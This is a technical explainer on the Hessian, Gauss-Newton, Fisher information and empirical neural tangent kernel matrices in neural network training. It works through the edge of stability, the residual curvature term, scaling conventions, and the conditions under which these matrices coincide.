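# The Hessian, the Fisher information matrix and the empirical neural tangent kernel in neural network training

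## How the curvature of a training loss is measured

The Hessian, the Fisher information matrix and the empirical neural tangent kernel are matrices that describe how a neural network and its training loss respond to small changes in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Hessian gives the curvature of the loss. Working with it takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compute one of the other two, or a close relative, instead. Under some conditions these matrices are provably equal or share their nonzero eigenvalues, but under others neither is true. Some of the evidence that they agree concerns only the largest eigenvalue of each.

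### Parameters, outputs and losses

A network is a function f(x, θ). It takes an input x, such as an image, together with a list θ of P parameters, and returns m numbers, its outputs. A classifier has one output per class. These raw scores are known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

A loss function scores the outputs f against the right answer y. The two that matter here are half the squared error, ½‖f − y‖², and softmax cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Squared error also works for classification if y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.

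Squared error and cross-entropy curve differently as functions of the network's outputs. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) give the second derivatives in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. For half the squared error, the matrix of second derivatives is the identity, whatever the network predicts. For cross-entropy, it is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. With two classes, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 2p₁(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the probability of the first class. It equals 0.5 when both classes are equally probable and about 0.02 when one class has probability 99%, so cross-entropy flattens out as predictions become confident.

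The training loss is the average over all N training examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Full-batch gradient descent lowers the training loss L by repeating the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient (the vector of first derivatives) and η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over every example is slow, so almost everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which replaces L at each step with the average loss on a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. Each mini-batch has its own loss, gradient and curvature, and their averages over random mini-batches equal the full-batch values.

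### The Hessian and its eigenvalues

The Hessian H is the P × P matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Near the current parameters, it and the gradient together give a quadratic approximation to the loss after a small move d:

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + dᵀ∇L(θ) + ½ dᵀHd

The curvature of the loss along a unit vector v is vᵀHv, the second derivative of the loss in that direction. A unit eigenvector u of H satisfies Hu = λu, so the curvature along it is the eigenvalue λ. Since H is symmetric, it has P perpendicular eigenvectors, and the curvature along any v is an average of their eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of v along the eigenvectors. No direction therefore has greater curvature than the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For the Hessian of the full training loss, this largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. It is only one of P eigenvalues,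 so two very different Hessians can have the same sharpness.

A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian means that the loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvector. The quadratic approximation then falls to minus infinity in that direction, although the real loss does not, because neither squared error nor cross-entropy can be negative.

Negative eigenvalues also occur in larger experiments. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. The runs used AdamW, an optimizer that gives each parameter its own effective step size, so the team measured a Hessian rescaled accordingly. Negative curvature persisted through pretraining, but after the initial warm-up its size stayed below about a tenth of the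 largest positive eigenvalue. They also point out that the usual method, which uses a single mini-batch, exaggerates negative curvature, because the smallest eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian is on average at or below that of the full Hessian.

### The rule of 2 divided by the step size

Curvature limits how large a step can be. The simplest case has one parameter x and the loss ½ax² with a > 0, whose curvature is a and whose minimum is at zero. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

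x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

and t steps multiply the starting point by (1 − ηa)ᵗ. The iterates shrink toward the minimum only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. If a lies between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. Beyond 2/η each step lands farther away on the opposite side, and the distance grows exponentially.

With many parameters, the same calculation applies to each eigenvector separately, so gradient descent diverges if even one eigenvalue exceeds the threshold 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09, the threshold is about 22, and gradient descent converges in both directions. At 0.11, the threshold is about 18. Each step then multiplies the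 error along the steep direction by 1 − 0.11 × 20 = −1.2, so that error grows about 38-fold in twenty steps, while the error along the gentle direction keeps shrinking.

When an eigenvalue a is negative, the multiplier is 1 + η|a|, which exceeds 1 for every positive step size η, so a smaller step slows the divergence but cannot prevent it. Cai and colleagues found that, in practice, the quadratic approximation diverged at any step size while the actual training stayed stable.

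A network's loss is not quadratic, so the rule alone doesn't determine how much curvature training will produce. Cohen and colleagues measured it during full-batch gradient descent. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it crossed 2/η, the parameters began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic model predicts. Contrary to the model, training then neither diverged nor stalled. The sharpness hovered at or slightly above 2/η, and the loss fluctuated over short stretches but fell over long ones. They call this regime the edge of stability. In one run on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), the step size was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. When they cut the step size mid-training from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new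 threshold of 300. The effect appeared with both losses, though with cross-entropy the sharpness typically falls at the end of training, when confident predictions flatten the loss.

Part of the explanation is bookkeeping. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, starts from an exact formula for how one gradient step d changes the loss:

change in loss = −½‖d‖² (2/η − r)

Here r is an average of the curvature along the step. Summing over a whole run shows that the average of r, weighted by squared step length, equals 2/η minus twice the total drop in loss divided by the total squared step length. The loss can only drop by a limited amount, so as the total squared step length grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the average approaches 2/η. But a run with a very small step size can settle into a minimum before that total grows large, and its curvature can then stay below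 2/η throughout, as it did in the smallest-step runs of Cohen and colleagues. The formula also applies only to curvature along the step, which can be lower than the sharpness.

In SGD, unlike in full-batch training, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports that a different quantity, Batch Sharpness, settles at 2/η instead. For language models, Cai and colleagues counted a checkpoint as at the edge if a slightly larger step size would make the local quadratic model diverge after they compensated for its negative curvature. Many of their checkpoints met this criterion, but others did not, particularly after large cuts to the step size or at small batch sizes.

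### Why researchers use substitutes for the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with P parameters has P² entries. For ten million parameters, a tiny network by current standards, that is 10¹⁴ numbers, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each, so nobody stores the full matrix. Software can instead multiply the Hessian by a given vector without forming the matrix, by differentiating twice. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, rescaling each time, until the vector lines up with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.

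Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that even these methods can need hundreds of iterations, and that fast implementations of attention, the core operation of language models, often lack the required second derivatives. Most studies had therefore stayed at around ten million parameters. Kalra and colleagues avoid the Hessian by searching along the direction of the training update for the smallest step size that increases the loss, then dividing 2 by that step size. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and they used it to find progressive sharpening in a model with seven billion parameters. The result reflects curvature along the update, which equals the sharpness only if the loss is close to quadratic and the update points along the top eigenvector.

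Other researchers replace the Hessian with a matrix that has more structure. Four such matrices recur in the literature, and two of them involve the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. J has one row for each output on each example.

- The Gauss-Newton matrix G is the Hessian that the loss would have if the network were linear in its parameters, and the rest of the true Hessian is the residual term R.
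- The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn at random from the network's own predictions.
- The gradient second-moment matrix C, which many papers call the empirical Fisher, is the same average with the true training labels.
- The empirical neural tangent kernel K is the matrix JJᵀ, whose entries measure how similarly any two outputs respond to a change in the parameters.

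The advantage of the substitutes G, F and C over H is that they need only first derivatives of the network. They have exactly as many entries as H. K can be small, since for a mini-batch of 128 images in ten classes it has 1,280 rows, however many parameters the network has.

A better argument against H is that it can have negative eigenvalues. Many optimization methods choose each step by minimizing a quadratic approximation to the loss, which has no minimum if H has a negative eigenvalue. G, F and C never have negative eigenvalues for either of the two losses above. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, Martens (2014) adds that negative curvature deserves less trust anyway, because a loss that cannot decrease forever must eventually curve upward. Several groups have found that G works much better than H for training networks, though Martens acknowledges that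 the convergence theory in the same paper does not fully explain why.

The substitutes also have theory behind them that the Hessian lacks. F measures, to second order, how far a change in the parameters shifts the network's predicted distribution, and this shift does not depend on how the network is parameterized. K is part of a theory of extremely wide networks, in which it barely changes during training. These results make it very tempting to treat a substitute as if it were the Hessian.

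### One scaling convention

From here on, squared error means half the sum of squares over the outputs. Losses, G, F and C are all averages over examples. K is JJᵀ with no averaging, so its eigenvalues are divided by N when compared with those of G, F and C. Martens uses the same convention for the loss, G and F.

Much of the literature and most software define the squared error differently. PyTorch's default, `torch.nn.functional.mse_loss`, averages over both examples and outputs and has no factor of one half. With m outputs, it is 2/m times the loss defined here, or one fifth of it for ten classes, and every eigenvalue of the Hessian scales by the same factor. If a researcher takes the Hessian from that loss but computes G by hand as JᵀJ/N, the two will differ fivefold with ten outputs even where they should be identical. With two outputs the factor is 1, so the inconsistency has no effect.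 A mismatch in conventions can also hide a real difference. If the true sharpness is half the top eigenvalue of G, computing the Hessian from an otherwise identical loss without the factor of one half doubles the measured sharpness and makes the two appear to match.

The size of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues depends on whether the matrix is summed or averaged over examples. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) uses the sum, so on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 the eigenvalues are 50,000 times those of the averaged matrix.

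Specialists also make this mistake. In an appendix on quadratic losses, Andreyev and Beneventano omit the factor of one half, so the Hessian of their loss is 2H, where H is the average of the matrices in the quadratic. Their update rule correctly contains 2ηH, but they give the stability condition as η < 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. The correct condition for that update is η < 1/λ. Their main definition of Batch Sharpness uses the Hessian of the loss itself and does not have this problem.

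The 2/η rule holds under any scaling convention, provided that the sharpness and the step size refer to the same loss. Doubling the loss doubles the sharpness and halves the largest stable step size. Multiplying a matrix by a constant does not change its eigenvectors or the ratios between its eigenvalues, so these are safer to compare across papers than the eigenvalues themselves.

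## The Gauss-Newton matrix and the part of the Hessian it leaves out

The parameters affect the loss only through the network's outputs, so the Hessian of the training loss is the sum of two terms. The Gauss-Newton matrix G contains the curvature due to the loss function being curved in the outputs, and the residual term R contains the curvature due to the outputs being nonlinear in the parameters.

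### Deriving H = G + R

Take a single example and let eₖ = ∂ℓ/∂fₖ be the derivative of its loss with respect to output k. For half the squared error, eₖ = fₖ − yₖ. For cross-entropy, eₖ = pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In both cases eₖ is the error in output k. The chain rule gives the gradient:

∂ℓ/∂θⱼ = Σₖ eₖ ∂fₖ/∂θⱼ

Both factors in each term depend on the parameters, so differentiating again with the product rule gives two sums:

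∂²ℓ/∂θⱼ∂θₗ = Σₖ (∂eₖ/∂θₗ)(∂fₖ/∂θⱼ) + Σₖ eₖ ∂²fₖ/∂θⱼ∂θₗ

The error changes only because the outputs change, so ∂eₖ/∂θₗ = Σₙ Aₖₙ ∂fₙ/∂θₗ. Here A is the output curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Substituting this and averaging over the examples gives

H = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²fₖ(xᵢ) = G + R

where Jᵢ holds the m rows of the Jacobian that belong to example i, and ∇²fₖ(xᵢ) is the P × P matrix of second derivatives of output k. Only R contains second derivatives of the network, and each one counts in proportion to the error in its output.

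How H splits into G and R depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) give an extreme case in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. If the whole calculation from parameters to loss counts as the loss function, the network is just the identity map, so R is zero and G equals H. The usual choice for cross-entropy, also used here, is to end the network at the logits and count the softmax as part of the loss. G then also equals the Fisher matrix F.

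### G is the Hessian of a linearized network

If we replace the network with its linear approximation around the current parameters, a move d changes the outputs from f to f + Jd. At d = 0, this linearized network has the same outputs and Jacobian as the original, and hence the same A, but its outputs have zero second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The Hessian of its loss at d = 0 is therefore exactly G. For this reason, *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) calls R the nonlinear modeling error. R also depends on how the Jacobian changes as the parameters move, because ∇²fₖ is the derivative of the Jacobian's kth row.

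The curvature of G along a direction v is

vᵀGv = (1/N) Σᵢ (Jᵢv)ᵀAᵢ(Jᵢv)

which cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs. Squared error has A = I, so each term is the squared length of Jᵢv. For softmax cross-entropy, uᵀAu = Σₖ pₖuₖ² − (Σₖ pₖuₖ)², which is the variance of the numbers uₖ under the predicted probabilities. A matrix with no negative curvature in any direction is positive semidefinite, and G has this property for both losses.

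Any negative curvature in H therefore comes from R. If H has an eigenvalue of −c, then R has curvature of −c or lower along that eigenvector, because G never has negative curvature. So the negative curvature that Cai and colleagues found throughout language-model pretraining is direct evidence that R is nonzero. They rescaled the Hessian for AdamW, but this does not affect the argument because it rescales G and R in the same way.

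G is also zero in many directions. The Jacobian has Nm rows, so G has at most Nm nonzero eigenvalues. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so this limit is 500,000. A network with ten million parameters then has at least 9.5 million independent directions in which the outputs do not change to first order. Any curvature of the loss in these directions comes from R.

### A network with two parameters

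The network f = ab, with one training example and half the squared error, is small enough to work out by hand. Its Jacobian is (b, a), and its only nonzero second derivative is ∂²f/∂a∂b = 1. With e = ab − y, the two matrices are

G = [[b², ab], [ab, a²]] and R = e × [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

At a = 2 and b = 1 the output is 2. G is [[1, 2], [2, 4]] whatever the target, with eigenvalues 5 and 0. H depends on the target:

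| Target | Error e | H | Eigenvalues of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [[1, 3], [3, 4]] | 5.85 and −0.85 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | [[1, 2.1], [2.1, 4]] | 5.08 and −0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | [[1, 2], [2, 4]] | 5 and 0 |
| 3 | −1 | [[1, 1], [1, 4]] | 4.30 and 0.70 |

Whether the sharpness is above or below the top eigenvalue of G depends on the sign of the error. With a target of 1, it is above, so a step size of 0.38 would be below the step-size limit calculated from G (0.4) but above the one calculated from H (0.34). With a target of 3, the sharpness is below the top eigenvalue of G, and H has no negative eigenvalue.

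The zero eigenvalue of G corresponds to the direction (2, −1), in which a rises and b falls so that the output stays the same to first order. The second-order change lowers the output to 2 − 0.4t² after a move of length t. This drop reduces the loss if the target is below 2 and increases it if the target is above 2, so the loss curves downward in the first case and upward in the second. The linearized network's output doesn't change in this direction, so its loss is flat.

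At a target of 1.9, the top eigenvalue of G is within 2% of the sharpness. The other eigenvalue is −0.08 for H but zero for G, a relative error of 100%.

### When G and H are equal, and how far apart they can be

G equals H exactly when the sum that defines R is zero. This is certain in two cases:

- The network is linear in its parameters, so that every ∇²fₖ(xᵢ) is zero. The errors can then be of any size.
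- The outputs match every target, a state known as interpolation. Every eᵢₖ is then zero, and the network can be as nonlinear as it likes.

The terms can also cancel by chance. If the network ab has output 2 and two copies of the same example have targets 1 and 3, the errors are +1 and −1 and R is zero, although the network fits neither target. So G = H does not imply a good fit. But nonzero errors and a nonlinear network alone give no reason to expect exact cancellation.

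Between these cases, the size of the errors limits the difference. Let β be a number that no eigenvalue of any ∇²fₖ(xᵢ) exceeds in absolute value, and let ‖R‖ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of R. Then

‖R‖ ≤ β × (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ |eᵢₖ|

Kunstner and colleagues prove this for a summed loss. (Their printed statement has ‖R‖² on the left, but the proof bounds ‖R‖.) By Weyl's inequality for symmetric matrices, each eigenvalue of H is within ‖R‖ of the eigenvalue of G with the same rank by size. The network ab has β = 1, so the bound is 1 when the target is 1. ‖R‖ equals this bound, and the eigenvalues of H differ from those of G by 0.85.

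For squared error, the average absolute error is at most √(2mL), where L is the training loss, so ‖R‖ ≤ β√(2mL). If β stays the same, cutting the loss by a factor of 100 cuts this bound by only a factor of 10. In a deep network, β usually changes as the weights change, and finding its value requires examining second derivatives, which using G was meant to avoid.

### A low loss does not make G accurate everywhere

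The bound limits only the absolute size of R, so R can still be larger than G where G is tiny. Rhee and Byun (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians*, prove that this can happen at very low loss. They study least squares with a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − d‖², which pulls the parameters toward a chosen center d and adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With a summed loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix becomes JᵀJ + λI. They measure relative error as the largest ratio, over all directions, of the residual term's curvature to this matrix's curvature.

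The theorem concerns the set of all parameters whose penalized loss is below a small threshold proportional to λ. It has several assumptions:

- There are more parameters than outputs.
- Near a reference point, the second derivatives are bounded and do not change too abruptly.
- The outputs can move in any direction there, to first order.
- The surface of parameters that all give the same outputs is curved, and the amount of curvature stays within a factor of two as the targets vary.

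Under these assumptions, every global minimizer has a relative error below (1 + √2)/8, or about 0.30. The same low-loss set also contains a point where the relative error is at least 15/8 and the Hessian is indefinite (it has both positive and negative eigenvalues). In one direction at that point, the Gauss-Newton matrix has curvature λ, while the true curvature is −7λ/8 or lower. The result holds for every positive λ up to a fixed cap, so reducing λ does not eliminate such points.

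An example is the network ab with the ridge center at (2, 1), λ = 0.001 and a target of 1.9975. At the center, the error is 0.0025 and the penalized loss is about three millionths. Along (2, −1), JᵀJ contributes nothing to the curvature, the ridge contributes 0.001 and R contributes −0.8 × 0.0025 = −0.002. The Gauss-Newton curvature is therefore 0.001 and the true curvature is −0.001, a relative error of 2. At the minimizer, about 0.001 away, the network's error is roughly 0.0000005, so the relative error in the curvature is at most about 0.0005.

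The error is so much smaller at the minimizer because the total gradient is zero there. The gradients of the data loss and the ridge penalty cancel, which forces the error to be small compared with λ. Rhee and Byun turn this idea into a test. Under conditions on the loss, the Jacobian and the second derivatives, G is accurate at any point where the gradient is small enough relative to λ. When the relative error is below 0.30, the Gauss-Newton step achieves at least 90% of the largest reduction that any step could make in the true quadratic approximation.

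However, large errors do not always make the Gauss-Newton matrix inaccurate in the flat directions. In another of their examples, one output has all the error, and only a different output curves in the direction that J maps to zero. Several standard bounds, which multiply an overall error by an overall second derivative, allow a relative error of 2 or more, but the actual relative error is below 1/2048.

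The theorem shows only that bad points exist. It doesn't estimate how common they are or establish whether training goes near them, and its smoothness assumption fails at the kinks of some popular activation functions. It also has little bearing on the sharpness. At the bad point of the ab example, the top eigenvalues of the true Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix are about 5.003 and 5.001. The disagreement is confined to an almost flat direction, but most directions in a large network are almost flat.

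### Squared error and cross-entropy near a perfect fit

Textbooks usually justify dropping R on the grounds that the errors are small. For squared error this argument is sound, with the reservations above. As the outputs approach the targets, R shrinks in proportion to the errors. A stays equal to the identity, so G keeps its size as long as the Jacobian does.

Cross-entropy is different because the output curvature shrinks too. Consider a binary classifier with a single logit z, the difference between the two logits of a softmax classifier. Let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the probability of the correct class. The loss −log p has first derivative −(1 − p) and second derivative p(1 − p), so for one example

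H = p(1 − p) ∇z∇zᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²z

where the first term is G and the second is R. The factor in front of R is 1/p times the factor in front of G. As the classifier becomes confident, this ratio falls toward 1 and never below it.

| Size of error | Output curvature, squared error | Error ÷ curvature | Output curvature, cross-entropy | Error ÷ curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
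| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 1.001 |

In *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) cover any number of classes. If the correct class has probability 1 − ε, the largest eigenvalue of A is at most 2ε, and the absolute errors add up to exactly 2ε. They conclude that the Hessian tends to zero as predictions approach the labels, if the first and second derivatives of the logits stay bounded. Both G and R vanish in this limit, but the result does not imply that R becomes small relative to G.

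Any advantage for G must then come from the derivatives of the network. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logit z by cᴸ, as happens in a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms. The first derivatives of z are then multiplied by cᴸ⁻¹ and the second derivatives by cᴸ⁻². G contains a product of two first derivatives, so apart from the factors that depend on p, it is multiplied by c²ᴸ⁻², while R is multiplied by cᴸ⁻². The ratio of R to G is therefore multiplied by c⁻ᴸ, so it falls in proportion to 1/z.

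Along the direction of the weight vector itself, Euler's identities for homogeneous functions make the ratio exact:

|R| / G = (L − 1) / (L p z)

For two layers, the relative size of R is about 0.10 at z = 5 and 0.05 at z = 10, so it only halves while the cross-entropy loss falls about 148-fold. A confident classifier's loss is about e⁻ᶻ, so under cross-entropy the relative size of R falls only like 1/log(1/loss). Under squared error, a 148-fold fall in the loss reduces the error about 12-fold and, near the target, reduces the relative size of R by the same factor.

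This calculation assumes that the classifier is already correct and that all weights grow together. Real training also changes the direction of the weight vector, which can raise or lower the ratio. Like any comparison of overall size, the calculation does not apply to directions in which the Jacobian is zero, because G is zero there and only R contributes to the Hessian.

So a good fit under cross-entropy is a weak reason to ignore R, though R may still be relatively small for other reasons. G is an average of positive semidefinite matrices, so the contributions of different examples cannot cancel, whereas the terms of R are multiplied by errors of both signs and can. In a network that Cohen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the top eigenvalue of G stayed close to that of H throughout training. When they removed A from G, the top eigenvalue rose for the whole run, even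 as the sharpness fell at the end. The late fall in sharpness therefore came from the output curvature and not from a shrinking Jacobian.

A network cannot fit ordinary labels exactly under cross-entropy, because a probability of 1 requires an infinite logit. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class, for example to 0.9, so finite logits can fit the targets exactly. At that fit R is zero and, in the binary case, A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so cross-entropy behaves like squared error. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that with label smoothing, the largest Hessian eigenvalue does not vanish late in training and the loss shows spikes typical of the edge of stability.

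When predictions are very confident, the quadratic approximation to the loss can also hold only over a very short distance, whether it uses H or G. Tang and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on division modulo 53 and examined a point of very low loss shortly before a loss spike. The correct logit exceeded the others by about 17 on average. Along the optimizer's preconditioned gradient, these gaps changed so quickly that the quadratic approximation held only over a distance on the order of 1/230,000 in the paper's units, comparable to a typical update. Farther out, the loss rose much faster than a quadratic. This happens even if the logits are linear in the parameters, because the loss is roughly exponential in the logits. G can therefore equal H and still poorly predict how a real step will change the loss.

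### Activation functions and the shape of R

The network's second derivatives depend on its activation function φ, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. ReLU returns max(0, u), so its slope is 0 for negative u and 1 for positive u, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at u = 0, where it is undefined. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that returns uΦ(u), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its second derivative is about 0.8 at u = 0 and approaches zero within a few units on either side.

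It is tempting to conclude that R vanishes for ReLU networks, but it does not. Take a network with one hidden layer, f = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x), where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. Its second derivatives are

- between two incoming weights of the same unit: aⱼ φ″(wⱼ · x) xxᵀ
- between the outgoing weight and the incoming weights: φ′(wⱼ · x) x
- between two outgoing weights: 0

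ReLU removes only the terms that contain φ″. The cross-layer terms contain φ′, so they remain whenever the unit is active. The smallest example is the network ab, where b is the incoming weight and a is the outgoing weight of an active unit. Here R, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out, has zeros on the diagonal and the error off the diagonal.

Dauphin and colleagues carry out the same calculation for fully connected networks of any depth. Every term within a layer contains φ″, as do all but one of the terms between two different layers. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) writes a diagonal entry of the Hessian, for a loss of half the squared error, as (∂f/∂θₖ)² + (f − y) ∂²f/∂θₖ². The second part depends on φ″, so only the square remains with ReLU.

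For a plain ReLU network away from its kinks, H and G therefore have the same diagonal, and so the same trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. In the ab example, the eigenvalues of H add up to 5 at every target. Comparing only the traces of H and G can't reveal R, however large it is. Comparing H and G one layer at a time can't reveal it either, because the network is locally linear in each layer's weights when the other layers stay fixed. The eigenvalues of R add up to zero, so if R is nonzero, it has both positive and negative eigenvalues. These results don't hold in general for networks that use GELU.

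Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, identify a likely source of confusion about ReLU. If every operation in the network is locally linear in its inputs, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the hidden activations equals its Gauss-Newton part. This isn't true of the Hessian with respect to the parameters, because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, and a product has a nonzero mixed derivative. They add that even the result for activations can fail in a ReLU network that contains normalization or multiplies activations together. The trace result also fails when layers share weights, because if a and b are the same parameter, ab becomes a², whose second derivative is 2.

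The kinks are harder to deal with. Automatic differentiation software sets the second derivative of ReLU to zero at the kink, which Bolshim and Kugaevskikh stress is a convention and not a true second derivative. A single training example rarely sits exactly on a kink, but a training step can carry many examples across one. Suppose 1,000 examples have outputs max(0, w − tᵢ), with the thresholds tᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1. For w in that range, their average is very close to w²/2, which has second derivative 1, but the software returns 0 at every w. The curvature comes from small changes of slope at the thousand kinks. A step of ordinary size crosses many of them, but neither G nor the computed H includes the resulting curvature.

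Dauphin and colleagues connect GELU and ReLU with the family of functions uΦ(βu), which is GELU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. The second derivative is large only within a distance of about 1/β from zero, where its height is proportional to β, and its integral is always 1. Many hidden units contribute φ″ terms to R at a typical point when β = 1, but very few do when β is large, and their contributions are then very large. This makes R computed at a single point a noisy measure of the surrounding loss landscape. Two networks with nearly identical outputs can therefore have very different residual terms, and Dauphin and colleagues find that this affects training methods that use the Hessian explicitly.

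## The Fisher information matrix and when it equals the other two

The training labels affect the residual term R only through the errors. If we replace the real labels with ones sampled from the network's predictions, the errors average to zero, and so does R, however nonlinear the network is. The Hessian averaged over these sampled labels is the Fisher information matrix F. For squared error and cross-entropy, F equals G throughout training. F equals H only under much stricter conditions, which depend on how well the predictions match the real labels.

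### Definition

To define F, the network's outputs f must specify a probability distribution r(y | f) over labels. The softmax provides one for a classifier. The loss is then the negative log-likelihood, −log r(y | f(x, θ)). Statisticians call g = ∇ log r(y | f(x, θ)), the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, the score. F is the average outer product of scores:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[g gᵀ], with y drawn from r(· | f(xᵢ, θ))

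The inputs xᵢ come from the training set, and the labels are drawn from the model's predicted distribution. For a classifier with ten classes, the expectation for each input is a sum of ten terms, one for each possible label, weighted by that label's predicted probability.

The textbook definition also averages over the true distribution of inputs. Martens points out that this distribution is rarely available, and that nobody has shown how to compute the exact average for high-dimensional networks with even one hidden layer. Averaging over the training inputs instead avoids the problem and makes F comparable with H, which is an average over the same inputs.

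F measures the shift in predictions as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a small parameter change d, this divergence is ½dᵀFd to second order. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, study the largest average KL divergence that a change of length at most ρ can cause, which to second order is ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of F. In a network with 5,393 parameters, small enough to compute F in full, this approximation stayed very close to the true maximum throughout training. The top eigenvalue of F therefore measures how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters, unlike the sharpness, which measures the curvature of the loss on particular labels.

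### The two forms of F

F is also the expected Hessian of the negative log-likelihood under the model's own labels:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[−∇² log r(y | f(xᵢ, θ))]

The proof relies on the fact that probabilities add up to one. Fix an input and write r for r(y | f(x, θ)). Since Σ_y r = 1 at every θ, differentiating twice gives Σ_y ∇²r = 0. (For continuous labels, integrals replace the sums.) Differentiating log r twice gives

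−∇² log r = ggᵀ − ∇²r / r

Taking the expectation means multiplying by r and summing over y. The last term then becomes −Σ_y ∇²r, which is zero, so the two expectations are equal.

As Martens notes, H and F are therefore averages of the same per-example Hessian, but H uses the real labels and F uses labels from the model.

The proof needs a log-likelihood that can be differentiated twice. The equality fails for the absolute error |y − f|, which is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Laplace distribution centered at f. The score with respect to f is always +1 or −1, so the expected outer product is 1, but the second derivative is 0 wherever it exists, because all the curvature is at the kink, where y = f.

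Soen and Sun, in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning* (2021), prove the equality for smooth activation functions and warn that the result does not cover ReLU networks. This problem is much milder than the Laplace one, because the location of a ReLU's kink depends on the parameters and the input but not on the label. If no training example sits exactly on a kink, the log-likelihood is smooth near the current parameters for every label, and the proof works. In the Laplace case the kink moves with the label, so an average over labels always includes it.

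### Why the residual term averages to zero

Under softmax cross-entropy, the error in output k is eₖ = pₖ − yₖ. A label drawn from the model is class k with probability pₖ, so yₖ has mean pₖ and eₖ has mean zero. The second derivatives ∇²fₖ do not depend on the label, so the expected value of Σₖ eₖ∇²fₖ is also zero, and the expected Hessian contains only the Gauss-Newton part. The same argument works for squared error, where labels drawn from the model have mean f.

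R does not cancel for a single sampled label. If a binary classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.8, the error in its logit is −0.2 four times out of five and +0.8 the rest of the time. This matters when estimating F by sampling labels, which often takes less compute than summing over all of them. Soen and Sun compare two such estimates, which average either the outer products or the Hessians over sampled labels. Both are correct on average, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of samples. But the Hessian estimate can have negative eigenvalues, which the outer-product estimate never has, because it contains whatever part of R has not cancelled. For a binary classifier at p = 0.5, the outer-product estimate is exact after one draw, because the squared error is 0.25 whichever label comes up.

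### When F equals G

By the chain rule, the score is Jᵢᵀ times the gradient of log r with respect to the outputs. The Jacobian does not depend on the label, so it comes out of the expectation:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀΦᵢJᵢ

where Φᵢ is the m × m Fisher matrix of the output distribution, taken with respect to the outputs. G has the same form with the output curvature Aᵢ in the middle. So F equals G if Φᵢ = Aᵢ for every example.

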